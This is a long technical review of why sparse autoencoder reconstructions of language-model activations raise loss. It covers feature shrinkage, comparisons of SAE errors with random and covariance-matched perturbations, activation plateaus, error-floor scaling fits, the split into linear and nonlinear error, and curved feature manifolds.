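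Bypass has a slight advantage in these comparisons because it carries the PC1 coefficient in addition to 64 latents. When Delisle and Tan removed this advantage by training with 63 latents, Qwen2.5-7B kept 99% of its improvement in content FVU. Each loss gap in the table comes from a single training run, which is a bigger concern for the small reductions. In a separate comparison averaged over three runs, bypass lowered the spliced model's loss by 0.043 nats in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 in Pythia-1.4b, but by less than 0.001 in GPT-2, so the 8.3% reduction for GPT-2 may be mostly noise.

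The same comparison included whitening, which rescales the activations before training so that their principal components have more nearly equal variances. This gives all directions similar weight, regardless of their effect on the loss. In Qwen2.5-7B, whitening made the total squared error 2.4 times as large but lowered the spliced model's loss by 0.040 nats. In GPT-2, it raised the loss by 0.022 nats, even though the content FVU fell slightly.

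This problem is smaller in many published SAEs because their developers normalise each activation or exclude the special tokens where massive activations occur. Delisle and Tan measured the ratio of content FVU to total FVU in several released collections. The median was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Llama Scope, OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs and Google's first Gemma Scope, but 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. Where the ratio is close to 1, an inflated variance score can't explain a surprisingly large loss gap.

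Massive activations also distort rankings of which latents matter most. Researchers often rank latents by how much the loss rises when they set one to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start. TopK limits how many latents are active but not how large they are, so several latents can rebuild PC1 together while their components in other directions cancel. For example, two unit vectors at 60° on either side of PC1 add up to a vector along it. Removing one breaks the cancellation and leaves a large error perpendicular to PC1, so the latent looks important even though a different set of latents could also have rebuilt PC1.

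Adding a small L1 penalty to GPT-2's TopK SAEs raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred across runs from 6% to 95%, while L0 and content FVU changed by less than 1%. The penalty favours latents that point along PC1 because a single coefficient along PC1 is smaller than the total of large coefficients that partly cancel. The L1 penalty does more harm in a ReLU SAE, where it has to produce all the sparsity.

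### Feature shrinkage

The L1 penalty shrinks each coefficient by $\lambda/2$, as long as the latents don't interfere with one another. If $\lambda/2$ is 0.5, a coefficient of 5 becomes 4.5, a coefficient of 1 becomes 0.5, and a coefficient of 0.4 becomes 0. Later layers normalise the length of their input, so shrinking every coefficient by the same proportion would have little effect on them. But subtracting a constant shrinks small coefficients proportionally more, which changes the reconstruction's direction as well as its length.

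Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, measured the effect in ReLU SAEs for the six layers of Pythia-70m. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions averaged 84% to 89% of the length of the true activations. Their simple theory predicts that a latent's shrinkage doesn't depend on how often it is active. But in the layer they analysed in detail, frequent latents needed more correction than rare ones, so the theory is incomplete.

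To correct the shrinkage, Wright and Sharkey froze the encoder, gave each latent an adjustable scale, and trained the scales and the decoder further without the sparsity penalty. The same latents stayed active on the same tokens. Averaged over the layers, the MSE fell by 9%, and the splice raised perplexity by 24% less. Adjusting only the scales reduced the MSE by 6% and the rise in perplexity by 16%.

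In individual layers, changes in MSE and loss were only loosely related. In the first layer, the MSE fell by only 3%, from 0.0159 to 0.0154, but the spliced model's perplexity fell from 93.8 to 78.8, a 0.175-nat reduction in loss. In the third layer, the MSE fell by 12%, but the loss fell by only 0.126 nats. One plausible reason is that shrinkage errors lie along the SAE's latents. If the latents correspond to directions that the model uses, the loss should be unusually sensitive to errors along them.

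Later SAEs addressed shrinkage during training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage in their Gated SAEs with a score that is 1 when reconstructions are the right size and lower when they are too small. In a one-layer model, Gated SAEs scored about 1, while ReLU SAEs scored below 1 and their scores fell as the penalty increased. Gated SAEs also needed about half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs for similar fidelity at many of the sites tested.

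A ReLU SAE can shrink activations even without an L1 penalty. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider a latent whose pre-activation is high when its feature is present and low, but sometimes still positive, when the feature is absent. Suppose it is 3 when the feature is present and up to 0.8 when it is absent. A ReLU can remove the false positives only if the encoder's offset drops by 0.8, which also reduces the true value to 2.2. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.8 removes the false positives and leaves the 3 unchanged. TopK has a similar effect.

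These methods greatly reduced the loss gap, by more than half in the earlier comparison of ReLU and TopK SAEs on Pythia-160m, but didn't close it. Delisle and Tan's ordinary TopK SAEs had no L1 penalty and still left gaps of 0.08 to 0.24 nats. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear map can predict part of the remaining error from the activation, and that this part isn't mainly shrinkage. Wes Gurnee (2024) also found that shrinkage doesn't explain why SAE errors raise the loss more than random errors of the same length.

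## Are autoencoder errors worse than random errors of the same size?

Comparing an SAE's errors with random errors of the same length tests whether an error's direction matters as well as its length. Wes Gurnee ran this test in March 2024 and found that the SAE's errors changed the model's predictions two to four times as much as the random errors did. In later experiments, most of this excess disappeared when the random errors varied in the way real activations do.

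### Gurnee's experiment

Gurnee used SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained on GPT-2 small's residual stream, with 32 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions. He evaluated them on 2 million tokens, in 16,000 sequences of 128. For each activation $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, he drew a random vector $x_\epsilon$ at the same distance from $x$:

$$\lVert x_\epsilon - x \rVert = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert = \epsilon .$$

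He ran the model with the reconstructions at one layer, ran it again with the random vectors, and compared both sets of predictions with the unmodified model's. The two substitutions have the same squared error, so any difference in their effects must come from the direction of the error.

The KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high for the reconstructions as for random errors of the same size, depending on the layer, and the loss gap was two to four times as large. The whole distribution of KL values was higher, so the difference wasn't due to a few extreme tokens. Gurnee called the errors pathological and proposed that researchers report this comparison whenever they evaluate an SAE.

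With SAEs for attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7, so in at least one layer the reconstructions did slightly less damage than random vectors. Gurnee had expected a smaller effect here because replacing attention outputs is a milder intervention.

### What the controls rule out

Gurnee also tried replacements that share only some properties with the reconstruction.

| Replacement for the true activation | What it shares with the reconstruction | Average KL divergence |
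|---|---|---|
| SAE reconstruction | Everything | High |
| Reconstruction rescaled to the true length | Direction | Slightly higher |
| Random vector at the same distance | Length of the error | Much lower |
| Random vector at the same angle to the true activation | Cosine similarity | Much lower |
| True activation rescaled to the reconstruction's length | Length | Almost zero |

The last row shows that shortening an activation without turning it has almost no effect, so shrinkage is not the main cause. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) similarly found that in Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, changes in direction raised the loss up to 42.9 times as much as changes in length did. Other architectures behaved differently.

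SAE errors may raise KL more than random errors partly because they accumulate over a passage while unrelated random errors partly cancel, but this can't be the main cause. Gurnee tested it by replacing the activation at token 32 only and following the predictions at the next 16 tokens, in 16,000 contexts. All the KL values fell, but the reconstruction's was still more than twice the random vector's at token 32, and also at token 33 in every layer except layer 11.

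Reconstructions are on average three times as harmful as random errors of the same size, but the ratio varies widely. For several individual tokens, Gurnee compared the reconstruction's effect at layer 6 with the effects of 500 random vectors. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random vector, and many others did far more.

Tokens with a large excess at one layer tended to have one at other layers too, so some tokens are consistently hard for these SAEs. The excess had no correlation with token frequency, although the 20 worst tokens at layer 6 looked rare. Rare tokens fill both ends of any such ranking because averages over few occurrences are noisy.

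### Competing explanations

Gurnee had no firm explanation, and readers of his post suggested several. The simplest blames the random vectors. A random vector spreads its length evenly over all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream, and if the later layers ignore many of these dimensions, much of the random error is harmless. In terms of the curvatures $h_i$ from the second-order expansion, the average KL divergence for small random errors is

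$$\text{KL}_{\text{random}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^2 \cdot \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i ,$$

which depends on the plain average of the curvature over all $d$ directions. Suppose the model responds equally to $m$ directions and ignores the rest. An error confined to those $m$ directions then does $d/m$ times as much damage as a random one. Ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 would mean that GPT-2 small responds to between about 350 and 170 of its 768 dimensions. Real curvatures vary more gradually than this, but the example shows that a ratio of this size needs no special defect in the SAE. This explanation predicts that the excess should vanish if the random errors are confined to directions in which activations normally vary.

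A more optimistic explanation is that SAEs have found the directions the model uses but get the coefficients slightly wrong. Later layers read an activation by taking its dot product with certain directions. A random vector of length 10 in 768 dimensions typically has a component of only $10/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.36$ along each one. If later layers filter out readings below some threshold, say 1, as interference, the random error has almost no effect. An error of the same length spread over four of these directions, if they are perpendicular, could change each reading by 5.

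On this view, if SAE errors do much more damage than random noise, that is a sign that the SAE works. One reader proposed testing this by slightly changing the coefficients of the active latents, without switching any on or off, and seeing whether this also does more damage than random noise. Gurnee thought the explanation made sense but doubted that it was complete. It predicts that reconstructions should nearly always be worse than random vectors, and at many tokens they weren't.

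A third possibility is that SAEs omit some features, particularly those that are active on many tokens or tend to occur together. GPT-2 small's position embeddings span about 20 dimensions, so an SAE might need 20 active latents to represent a token's position. A mention of Central Park might activate separate features for the park, New York City, the state and the country. Training with a sparsity penalty favors leaving some of these out. Random noise distorts every feature a little, which may do less harm than losing a few completely. If this is right, errors from sparser SAEs should do more damage than errors of the same size from less sparse ones.

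Gurnee also listed nonlinear features, insufficient training and peculiarities of GPT-2 as possible explanations. Some early evidence suggested that the result wasn't universal. One reader tested attention and MLP outputs in the first two layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70m, using random perturbations matched to the SAE errors by angle rather than distance. For GPT-2's first attention layer, the random perturbations produced a KL divergence of about 2.6, compared with 0.46 for the SAE.

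### Activation plateaus

The threshold explanation holds only if models ignore small disturbances. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found evidence that GPT-2 small ignores them. They rotated activations at an early layer in random directions while keeping their length fixed, and the KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started from artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the KL divergence rose immediately. An activation plateau is the range around a real activation in which changes hardly affect the output. *Characterizing stable regions* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes large regions of activation space within which the outputs are very similar.

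In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) took GPT-2 Large's early activations for "The house was big" and "The house was in" and moved gradually from one to the other at the last token. For some pairs of this kind, the output stays close to that of the first text for much of the way, then switches abruptly to that of the second, while for others it changes steadily.

Where plateaus occur, each layer makes them flatter and the boundary between them sharper. Holding the MLP outputs constant along the path eliminated the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect, so the MLPs cause most of the flattening.

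The choice of measure can exaggerate a plateau. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that KL divergence follows a step-like curve even for perturbations made just before the model computes its logits, where no layers remain to correct them. One reason is that KL divergence grows with the square of a small change, so it always starts out flat. When they instead measured the distance between final-layer activations, it rose steadily at first and then jumped, so the model dampens small perturbations without removing them completely.

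Heimersheim and Mendel interpret plateaus as error correction, which suppresses the interference that superposition causes. Lawrence Chan replied that plateaus don't require superposition. He argued that any model that performs well has to respond similarly to similar inputs, so its output should change little near real activations but need not be stable elsewhere. Heimersheim agreed that plateaus can't show whether superposition exists, but argued that Chan's account doesn't explain how the model achieves this stability.

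Plateaus also complicate Gurnee's comparison, because he compared the two kinds of error only at the length of the SAE's own error. If the plateau ends sooner in one direction than in another, the ratio between their effects depends on the length of the error. The ratio might be three for one SAE and quite different for another with smaller errors, even if both make errors in the same directions.

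### Baselines built from real activations

To see whether the excess comes from the choice of random vectors, researchers need random errors that resemble real variation in the activations. Heimersheim and Mendel moved each activation $x$ towards an unrelated real activation $x'$. They found that the output changed sooner than when they moved towards an artificial vector with matching covariance. They didn't test SAE errors, and their method turned out to have a flaw. Moving a fraction $t$ of the way gives

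$$x + t(x' - x) = (1 - t)\,x + t\,x' ,$$

so the perturbation removes part of the original activation as well as adding something new. At $t = 0.3$, 30% of the original is gone.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, corrected this by using the difference between two other activations, $x_1 - x_2$. If activations are sums of features plus a fixed offset, the offset cancels and the difference is

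$$x_1 - x_2 \approx \sum_i \left[f_i(x_1) - f_i(x_2)\right] d_i ,$$

a combination of feature directions that needn't have anything to do with $x$. Some of its coefficients are negative, which real features presumably never are, so the baseline is still somewhat artificial.

They compared five kinds of direction at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, again on about 2 million tokens. In the table, $r$ is an artificial activation drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

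| Direction of the perturbation | Follows the covariance of activations | Removes part of the original | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | No | No | Smallest |
| $r_1 - r_2$ | Yes | No | Larger |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | Yes | No | About the same as $r_1 - r_2$ |
| $r - x$ | Yes | Yes | Larger than $r_1 - r_2$ |
| $x' - x$ | Yes | Yes | Larger than $r - x$ |

Perturbations along $r_1 - r_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ have nearly equal effects, which undermines the earlier finding that directions towards real activations are special. Once the perturbation no longer removes part of the original activation, real activations have almost the same effect as artificial ones with the same covariance. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier post saying he had become less confident in that finding.

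Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's test. They confirmed that reconstructions change the predictions much more than uniformly random vectors at the same distance. But with either $r_1 - r_2$ or $x_1 - x_2$ as the baseline, the KL divergence was generally close to the SAE's. At layer 6 the two were nearly equal for SAEs with a range of L0 values. This is what the first explanation predicted. For small errors, a covariance-matched baseline replaces the plain average of the curvatures with approximately

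$$\frac{\sum_i v_i h_i}{\sum_i v_i},$$

where $v_i$ is the variance of the activations along direction $i$. The result therefore suggests that GPT-2 small is, on average, more sensitive in directions where its activations vary more.

The match isn't exact at every layer. In an earlier post on the same experiments, Daniel Lee describes the reconstruction's KL divergence as sometimes above and sometimes below that of the covariance-matched baseline, and leaves the reason open. It could be the baseline, the SAEs or the layers themselves. Engels and colleagues later summarised the follow-up work by writing that the effect disappears with the new baseline, a slightly stronger claim than the layer-by-layer results support.

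It is also debatable whether a fair baseline should leave the original activation intact. An SAE that misses a feature removes it from the activation, so its error contains part of the original. Removal seems especially harmful. Giglemiani and colleagues cite a finding by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic that switching a latent off affects the model much more than doubling it. The SAE's errors at layer 6 would probably look milder than random errors that also removed part of the original. The same errors can therefore be much worse than random, about average or better than average, depending on the random baseline used.

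### Do models treat SAE directions specially?

The new baseline reduces how much the other explanations need to account for, but it doesn't refute them. The threshold explanation requires the model to be unusually sensitive along the SAE's latents. Lee and Heimersheim found that all the latent directions they tried had more effect than uniformly random ones. But some had more effect than the covariance-matched baseline and some had less, depending on the type of SAE and its L0.

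Results on larger models are also mixed. *Finding features in transformers* (2026) tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-1.7B. It compared SAE latents with contrastive directions, such as the average difference between activations for matching English and Mandarin prompts. The models responded to contrastive directions at much smaller angles than to SAE latents, which mostly behaved like differences between random activations. The post treats this as evidence that SAEs have not found the features the models compute with.

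*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) found a slight preference for SAE latents using a different test. It measured how far an activation must rotate before the later layers respond strongly, first along each of two directions and then along mixtures of them. If $a$ and $b$ are the amounts of the two directions in a mixture, each divided by the amount needed on its own, the response begins roughly where

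$$a^p + b^p = 1 .$$

With $p = 2$, only the overall size of the rescaled perturbation matters. With a larger $p$, a mixture of directions has to be larger than a pure direction to have the same effect, as it would if each feature had its own threshold. The average $p$ was 2.28 for the most active latents of an SAE on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 2.42 for contrastive directions and 2.05 for differences between random activations.

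A $p$ of 2.28 means that an even mixture of two latents has to go only about 4% further than it would with $p = 2$. This small effect gives some support to the threshold explanation. The two tests are compatible, since a model can be slightly more sensitive to pure latents than to their mixtures and much more sensitive to contrastive directions than to pure latents. Both tests concern individual latents rather than reconstruction errors, so the evidence on whether autoencoder errors are worse than random errors of the same size still comes mainly from GPT-2 small.

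The idea that SAEs omit dense features also has partial support. Lee and Heimersheim rescaled the errors of ordinary SAEs at layer 6 to various lengths. At the same length, errors from SAEs with a lower L0 did more damage, as the idea predicts, but all of them did about as much damage as the covariance-matched baseline.

### How good an SAE's errors could be

Matching this baseline isn't a success for an SAE. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two unrelated activations consists of exactly the information that later layers use. If an SAE captured all the features and left out only noise, its errors should do far less damage than this difference does. The errors of the ordinary SAEs at layer 6 did about as much damage, which suggests that they still contain a good deal of information that the model uses. The choice of random errors for comparison also doesn't change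 the size of the loss gap.

End-to-end SAEs, trained to preserve the model's output, show that errors of this length can be much less harmful. Lee and Heimersheim tested two versions, one trained only on the output and one also trained to match the activations in later layers. Both versions' reconstructions were further from the true activations than those of ordinary (local) SAEs, but changed the model's predictions much less. When they stretched these errors, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. For comparison, the average distance between two real activations at that layer is about 82.

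The latents didn't have a correspondingly stronger effect on the output. Lee and Heimersheim compared a local SAE with an L0 of 30.9, an output-only SAE with an L0 of 27.5, and one that also matched later layers with an L0 of 31.4. The output-only SAE's latents had the least effect. For short perturbations, the local SAE's latents had more effect than the third SAE's, but the difference shrank as the perturbations grew. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that the output-only SAE's latents are spread more evenly over activation space, including directions rarely found in real activations. An SAE could then preserve the model's predictions partly by moving its errors into directions that don't affect the later layers, without finding more of the features the model uses.

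## What the unexplained error consists of

Widening an SAE reduces its squared error, but published fits suggest that some error would remain at any width. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on models from the GPT-4 family. For a fixed number of active latents, the error followed a power law plus a constant:

$$\text{FVU}(n) \approx A\,n^{-\alpha} + B .$$

Here $n$ is the number of latents. The term $A\,n^{-\alpha}$ approaches zero as $n$ grows, while $B$ is the error that remains however wide the SAE is. If $B$ is really above zero, wider SAEs can't close the loss gap unless the remaining error doesn't affect the model's loss.

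### The error floor

For SAEs with 32 active latents, the constants fitted by Gao and colleagues give $A \approx 1.49$, $\alpha \approx 0.16$ and $B \approx 0.20$. The predicted FVU is then 0.36 for an SAE with a million latents and 0.30 for one with 16 million. Halving the part of the FVU above the floor $B$ takes about 70 times as many latents. With 128 active latents, the error falls faster with width, but the floor only drops to 0.18.

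Gao and colleagues included a floor because their fits were substantially worse without one, though they had no clear reason to expect it. They suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, perhaps including unstructured noise. They also trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions. The error fell with an exponent of only 0.04 as width increased, compared with about 0.26 for real GPT-2 small activations. Doubling the width therefore cuts the error by less than 3% on noise and by about 16% on real activations. Over any practical range of widths, a noise component would look like a constant. Noise could therefore produce the floor, but the experiment doesn't show that real activations contain such noise.

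Google's Gemma 2 9B shows a similar curve. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, report the fit that Engels and colleagues obtained at layer 20 for SAEs with an L0 of about 60:

$$\text{FVU}(n) \approx 2.708\,n^{-0.317} + 0.186 .$$

Going from 16,384 latents to about a million lowers the fitted FVU from 0.31 to 0.22. The remaining 0.186 is extrapolated beyond the widths anyone has measured. Shi and colleagues point out that it describes the fitted curve and doesn't prove that the error is irreducible for every method.

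### Several quantities called dark matter

Researchers have used the term "dark matter" for several different things that SAEs leave out. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), it refers to very rare features that SAEs have not yet extracted. Elsewhere it usually means the share of the activations' variance that SAEs don't explain. For example, Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

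Circuit analyses trace how latents influence one another and the output, and error nodes represent whatever the sparse network failed to reconstruct. In these analyses, "dark matter" can mean either the share of influence that passes through error nodes, which was 39% in one 18-layer model, or the share of prompts that an analysis fails to explain. Anthropic's researchers judged that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

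Shi and colleagues, who collected these figures, warn that one cannot be converted into another because each is a fraction of a different quantity. The experiments below concern the unexplained variance.

### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues asked how much of an SAE's error a linear function of the activation can predict. They used the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and the Llama Scope SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and discarded the first 200 tokens of each, which SAEs reconstruct more easily. This also removed the massive activations at the first token and left about 247,000 activations.

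For each SAE, two linear regressions were fitted on 150,000 of the activations and scored on the rest. One predicts the error's squared length from the activation $x$, as $a^\top x$ for some vector $a$. The other predicts the whole error vector $e$, as $Bx$ for some matrix $B$. The score, $R^2$, is the fraction of the target's variance that the prediction accounts for.

| Target | $R^2$ | Effect of a wider SAE | Effect of a higher L0 |
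|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the error | 70% to 95% | Lower | Mostly higher |
| Error vector | 15% to 72% | Lower | Lower |

On Gemma 2 9B, the full activation predicted the error's length much better than the token's identity, the number of active latents, the activation's length or the model's loss did. In the first few layers, though, the token's identity predicted it better than the activation did.

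The length is easy to predict if the error is a sum of features that the SAE missed. Suppose the missed features have perpendicular unit directions $d_i$, and each one either is absent or has a fixed size $s_i$. Setting $a = \sum_i s_i d_i$ gives

$$a^\top x = \sum_{i\ \text{present}} s_i^2 = \lVert e \rVert^2 ,$$

provided that the features the SAE did learn are perpendicular to these. With overlapping directions and varying sizes the match is only approximate. Engels and colleagues could predict the squared length of the activations themselves almost perfectly, as one would expect if activations are sums of many such features.

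If an SAE ignores entire subspaces, its error includes the activation's projection onto them, which is a linear function of the activation and therefore predictable. Shrinkage would also produce a predictable error, but that error would be parallel to the activation. Gemma Scope's reconstructions were about 10% too short, yet the cosine similarity between the predicted error and the activation was only about 0.5, so shrinkage explains only part of what the regression predicted.

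### Linear and nonlinear error

The regression splits each error into the linear error $Bx$ and the nonlinear error $e - Bx$. Least squares makes the two uncorrelated, so the FVU is approximately the sum of their contributions.

At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, widening the SAEs at a fixed L0 (the average number of active latents per token) shrank the linear part of the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) but left the nonlinear part roughly constant. At other layers the nonlinear part fell slightly with width, though too few SAEs are available at those layers to be sure. Raising L0 reduced the nonlinear part. This fits the SAEBench measurements, where extra active latents reduced the loss gap more than extra width did.

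At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the linear and nonlinear errors were about the same size with 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 60, so each accounts for roughly 0.155 of the fitted FVU of 0.31. At a million latents, the fitted FVU falls to 0.22. If the nonlinear part stays at 0.155, its share of the error rises from half to about 70%. The fitted FVU levels off at 0.186, slightly above 0.155, so some linear error would also remain at any width.

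Larger SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues predicted a larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying a smaller SAE's error by a single constant. The predictions were accurate, although less so when the SAEs differed greatly in size. On individual tokens, too, the linear error shrank with width while the nonlinear error hardly changed. Researchers can therefore train a small SAE to predict where a large one will fail.

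To explain these patterns, Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources:

$$e = \underbrace{\sum_{i > m} f_i\, d_i}_{\text{missed features}} + \underbrace{\text{Dense}(x)}_{\text{not sparse}} + \underbrace{\text{Introduced}(x)}_{\text{SAE mistakes}} .$$

The SAE has learned the $m$ most common features and missed the rest. The dense term is the part of the activation that isn't a sparse sum of directions, which could be noise or a nonlinear representation. The introduced term comes from errors in the learned features' directions or coefficients. On this account, the linear error consists mostly of missed features and the dense term, while the nonlinear error consists mostly of the introduced term.

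Engels and colleagues tested the regression on artificial data where they controlled each source of error. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as if they were activations, ran them through the SAE again, and switched off some latents to imitate missed features. They added noise to the input to imitate the dense term and to the output to imitate the introduced term. The regression's estimates of the dense and introduced terms correlated with the corresponding noise at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. The method failed on sums of random directions, though, so its success depends on some property of the directions that SAEs learn.

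### Do the two parts differ in kind?

If the linear error consists of features that the SAE hasn't learned yet, a second SAE should be able to learn them. For the SAE with 16,384 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on the linear error and another on the nonlinear error. The SAE trained on the linear error left about 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on the nonlinear error.

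Llama 3.1 70B also wrote a description of each new latent from the texts that activate it, then used the description to predict which other texts would activate the latent. Across 1,000 latents from each SAE, the predictions scored about 5 percentage points higher for the linear error.

Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small and come from a single original SAE. Neither new SAE explained half of the variance in its part of the error, so training a second SAE did not capture most of the linear error. A broader test on 329 SAEs compared how well a linear regression on the activation predicts the squared length of each part. The prediction was notably worse for the nonlinear error, which suggests that it contains fewer sparse, nearly perpendicular features.

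Both the linear and nonlinear error contribute to the loss gap. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues replaced the activation with the reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear error. Restoring each part closed a share of the gap roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more from the linear error. The error that remains in wider SAEs at this layer therefore contributes to the gap, so a wider SAE with the same L0 would probably still leave a substantial loss gap.

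### Attempts to reduce the nonlinear error

Some of the error may come from the encoder. It computes all the coefficients in one pass, so it may choose poor latents even when the dictionary of directions contains better ones. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower procedure that builds each activation's code step by step, using the same number of active latents. The total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed. They guess that gradient pursuit corrects easy linear errors such as shrinkage. Choosing better latents from the same dictionary therefore seems to reduce the error only slightly, although gradient pursuit is a greedy search and may also miss the best code.

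Gemma Scope's reconstructions of the previous layer's residual stream, and of the attention and MLP outputs that follow it, predicted 4% to 14% of the variance in the nonlinear error at layer 20 and 6% to 10% of the variance in the total error. This could help circuit analyses assign some of the error to known latents, but it leaves at least 90% of the variance in the total error unexplained.

The reconstruction at layer 20 predicted 50% of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues caution against reading much into this figure, because the nonlinear error is by definition partly a function of the reconstruction.

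### What the regression leaves open

That dependence goes further than the 50% figure suggests. The error is $x - \hat{x}$, and $x$ is already a linear function of itself. The best linear prediction of the error is therefore $x$ minus the best linear prediction of $\hat{x}$. Subtracting this from the error leaves

$$\text{nonlinear error} = \left(\text{best linear prediction of } \hat{x} \text{ from } x\right) - \hat{x} .$$

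The nonlinear error is the part of the SAE's output that isn't a linear function of its input, with the sign reversed. This error is zero for a perfect SAE, and also for one that always returns zero. A large nonlinear error means that the SAE is imperfect and far from linear, but it doesn't show that the model's activations contain nonlinear features.

An SAE's error can be entirely nonlinear even when the feature is a single direction. Suppose the feature's coefficient is 0, 1 or 2, equally often, and the SAE has a threshold of 1.5. The SAE returns 0, 0 and 2, so its errors are 0, 1 and 0. The best straight line through these errors is flat, so a linear function of the activation predicts them no better than a constant. A threshold below 1 would remove the error.

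Missed features can also end up in the nonlinear error. Shi and colleagues describe two rare features that share one dimension. A linear readout can recover only half of each feature's variance, while a ReLU can recover nearly all of it. If the features are equally large and point in opposite directions, and an SAE learns only one of them, about half of the missed feature's variance would count as nonlinear error. Such overlaps are normal in superposition, though they are usually much milder than in this example.

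Linear error doesn't have to consist of interpretable features. Dense noise confined to its own subspace would also be perfectly predictable from the activation. The score for the error vector is the average of each coordinate's $R^2$, so a coordinate with little variance counts as much as one with a lot. An average of 50% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that half of the total squared error is linear.

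The regression therefore measures how the error relates to the activation but doesn't identify what causes the error. Testing a possible cause requires changing it, for example by giving the SAE fewer features to learn.

### Narrowing the training data

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs only on medical text, using about 195,000 questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens) and activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. If a general SAE misses features because it has too few latents for everything in its training data, an SAE of the same size trained on a narrow domain should miss fewer of that domain's features.

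O'Neill and colleagues' medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's at every L0 they compared, and recovered more of the loss. On Gemma 2 9B, the linear regressions predicted both the length of the error and the error vector less well for the medical SAEs than for Gemma Scope's. They conclude that the remaining error was smaller but more nonlinear, because their SAEs had captured most of the linear features in the medical domain.

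The smaller and less predictable error supports the idea that missed features make up much of the linear error. The increase in the nonlinear share is harder to interpret, because the share would rise if the linear error shrank and the nonlinear error stayed the same. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires, but the regression can't show this, since missed features may also contribute to the nonlinear error. The training text was also unusually uniform, mostly multiple-choice exam questions in one format, so less specialised domains may benefit less.

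### Curved and multidimensional features

Even with unlimited latents, an SAE may be poorly suited to representing some concepts, because each latent stands for one direction and models represent some concepts with several dimensions. For example, the days of the week form a circle in some models' activations. A feature manifold is a curve or surface like this, where position represents a value such as a day or a temperature.

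An SAE needs either many latents or a second active latent to reconstruct a circle accurately. Suppose activations lie on a unit circle and the SAE may use one latent at a time. With evenly spaced latents, the best reconstruction is the projection onto the nearest one, and the size of the error is the sine of the angle between the activation and that latent. Four latents leave 18% of the variance unexplained, eight leave 5%, and 24 leave 0.6%. If two latents may be active together, four are enough to reconstruct every point exactly.

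The error from covering a circle in this way is mostly nonlinear. With eight latents, about 95% of it can't be predicted linearly from the activation, even though the circle lies in a plane. Curved features could explain some of the nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found. But the error on a circle shrinks as the SAE uses more latents for it, so curved features alone don't explain a nonlinear part that stays constant.

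Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, examined how an SAE would divide its latents among many features. In their model, the SAE minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i),$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs, $n_i$ is the number of latents assigned to it, and $L_i$ is the loss that remains. If every feature is a single direction, one latent is enough for each, and an SAE with $N$ latents learns the $N$ most common features. If the frequencies also fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the total loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, a power law like the one researchers observe.

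Manifolds can slow the rate at which a growing SAE learns new features. If the loss on each manifold falls slowly with the number of latents $n_i$ assigned to it, as $n_i^{-\beta}$ with $\beta$ smaller than $\alpha$, then adding a latent to a common manifold often reduces the loss more than learning a new, rarer feature does. The number of features learned grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, where $N$ is the total number of latents. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a thousand times as many latents would learn only about 160 times as many features. In one simulation, a single common manifold took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million of them learned just 3 million features.

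Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a language model. Their toy experiments give some reason to doubt it. When the points on a manifold also varied in their distance from the origin, as real activations may, extra latents soon stopped helping the SAEs. The remaining latents could then learn rarer features.

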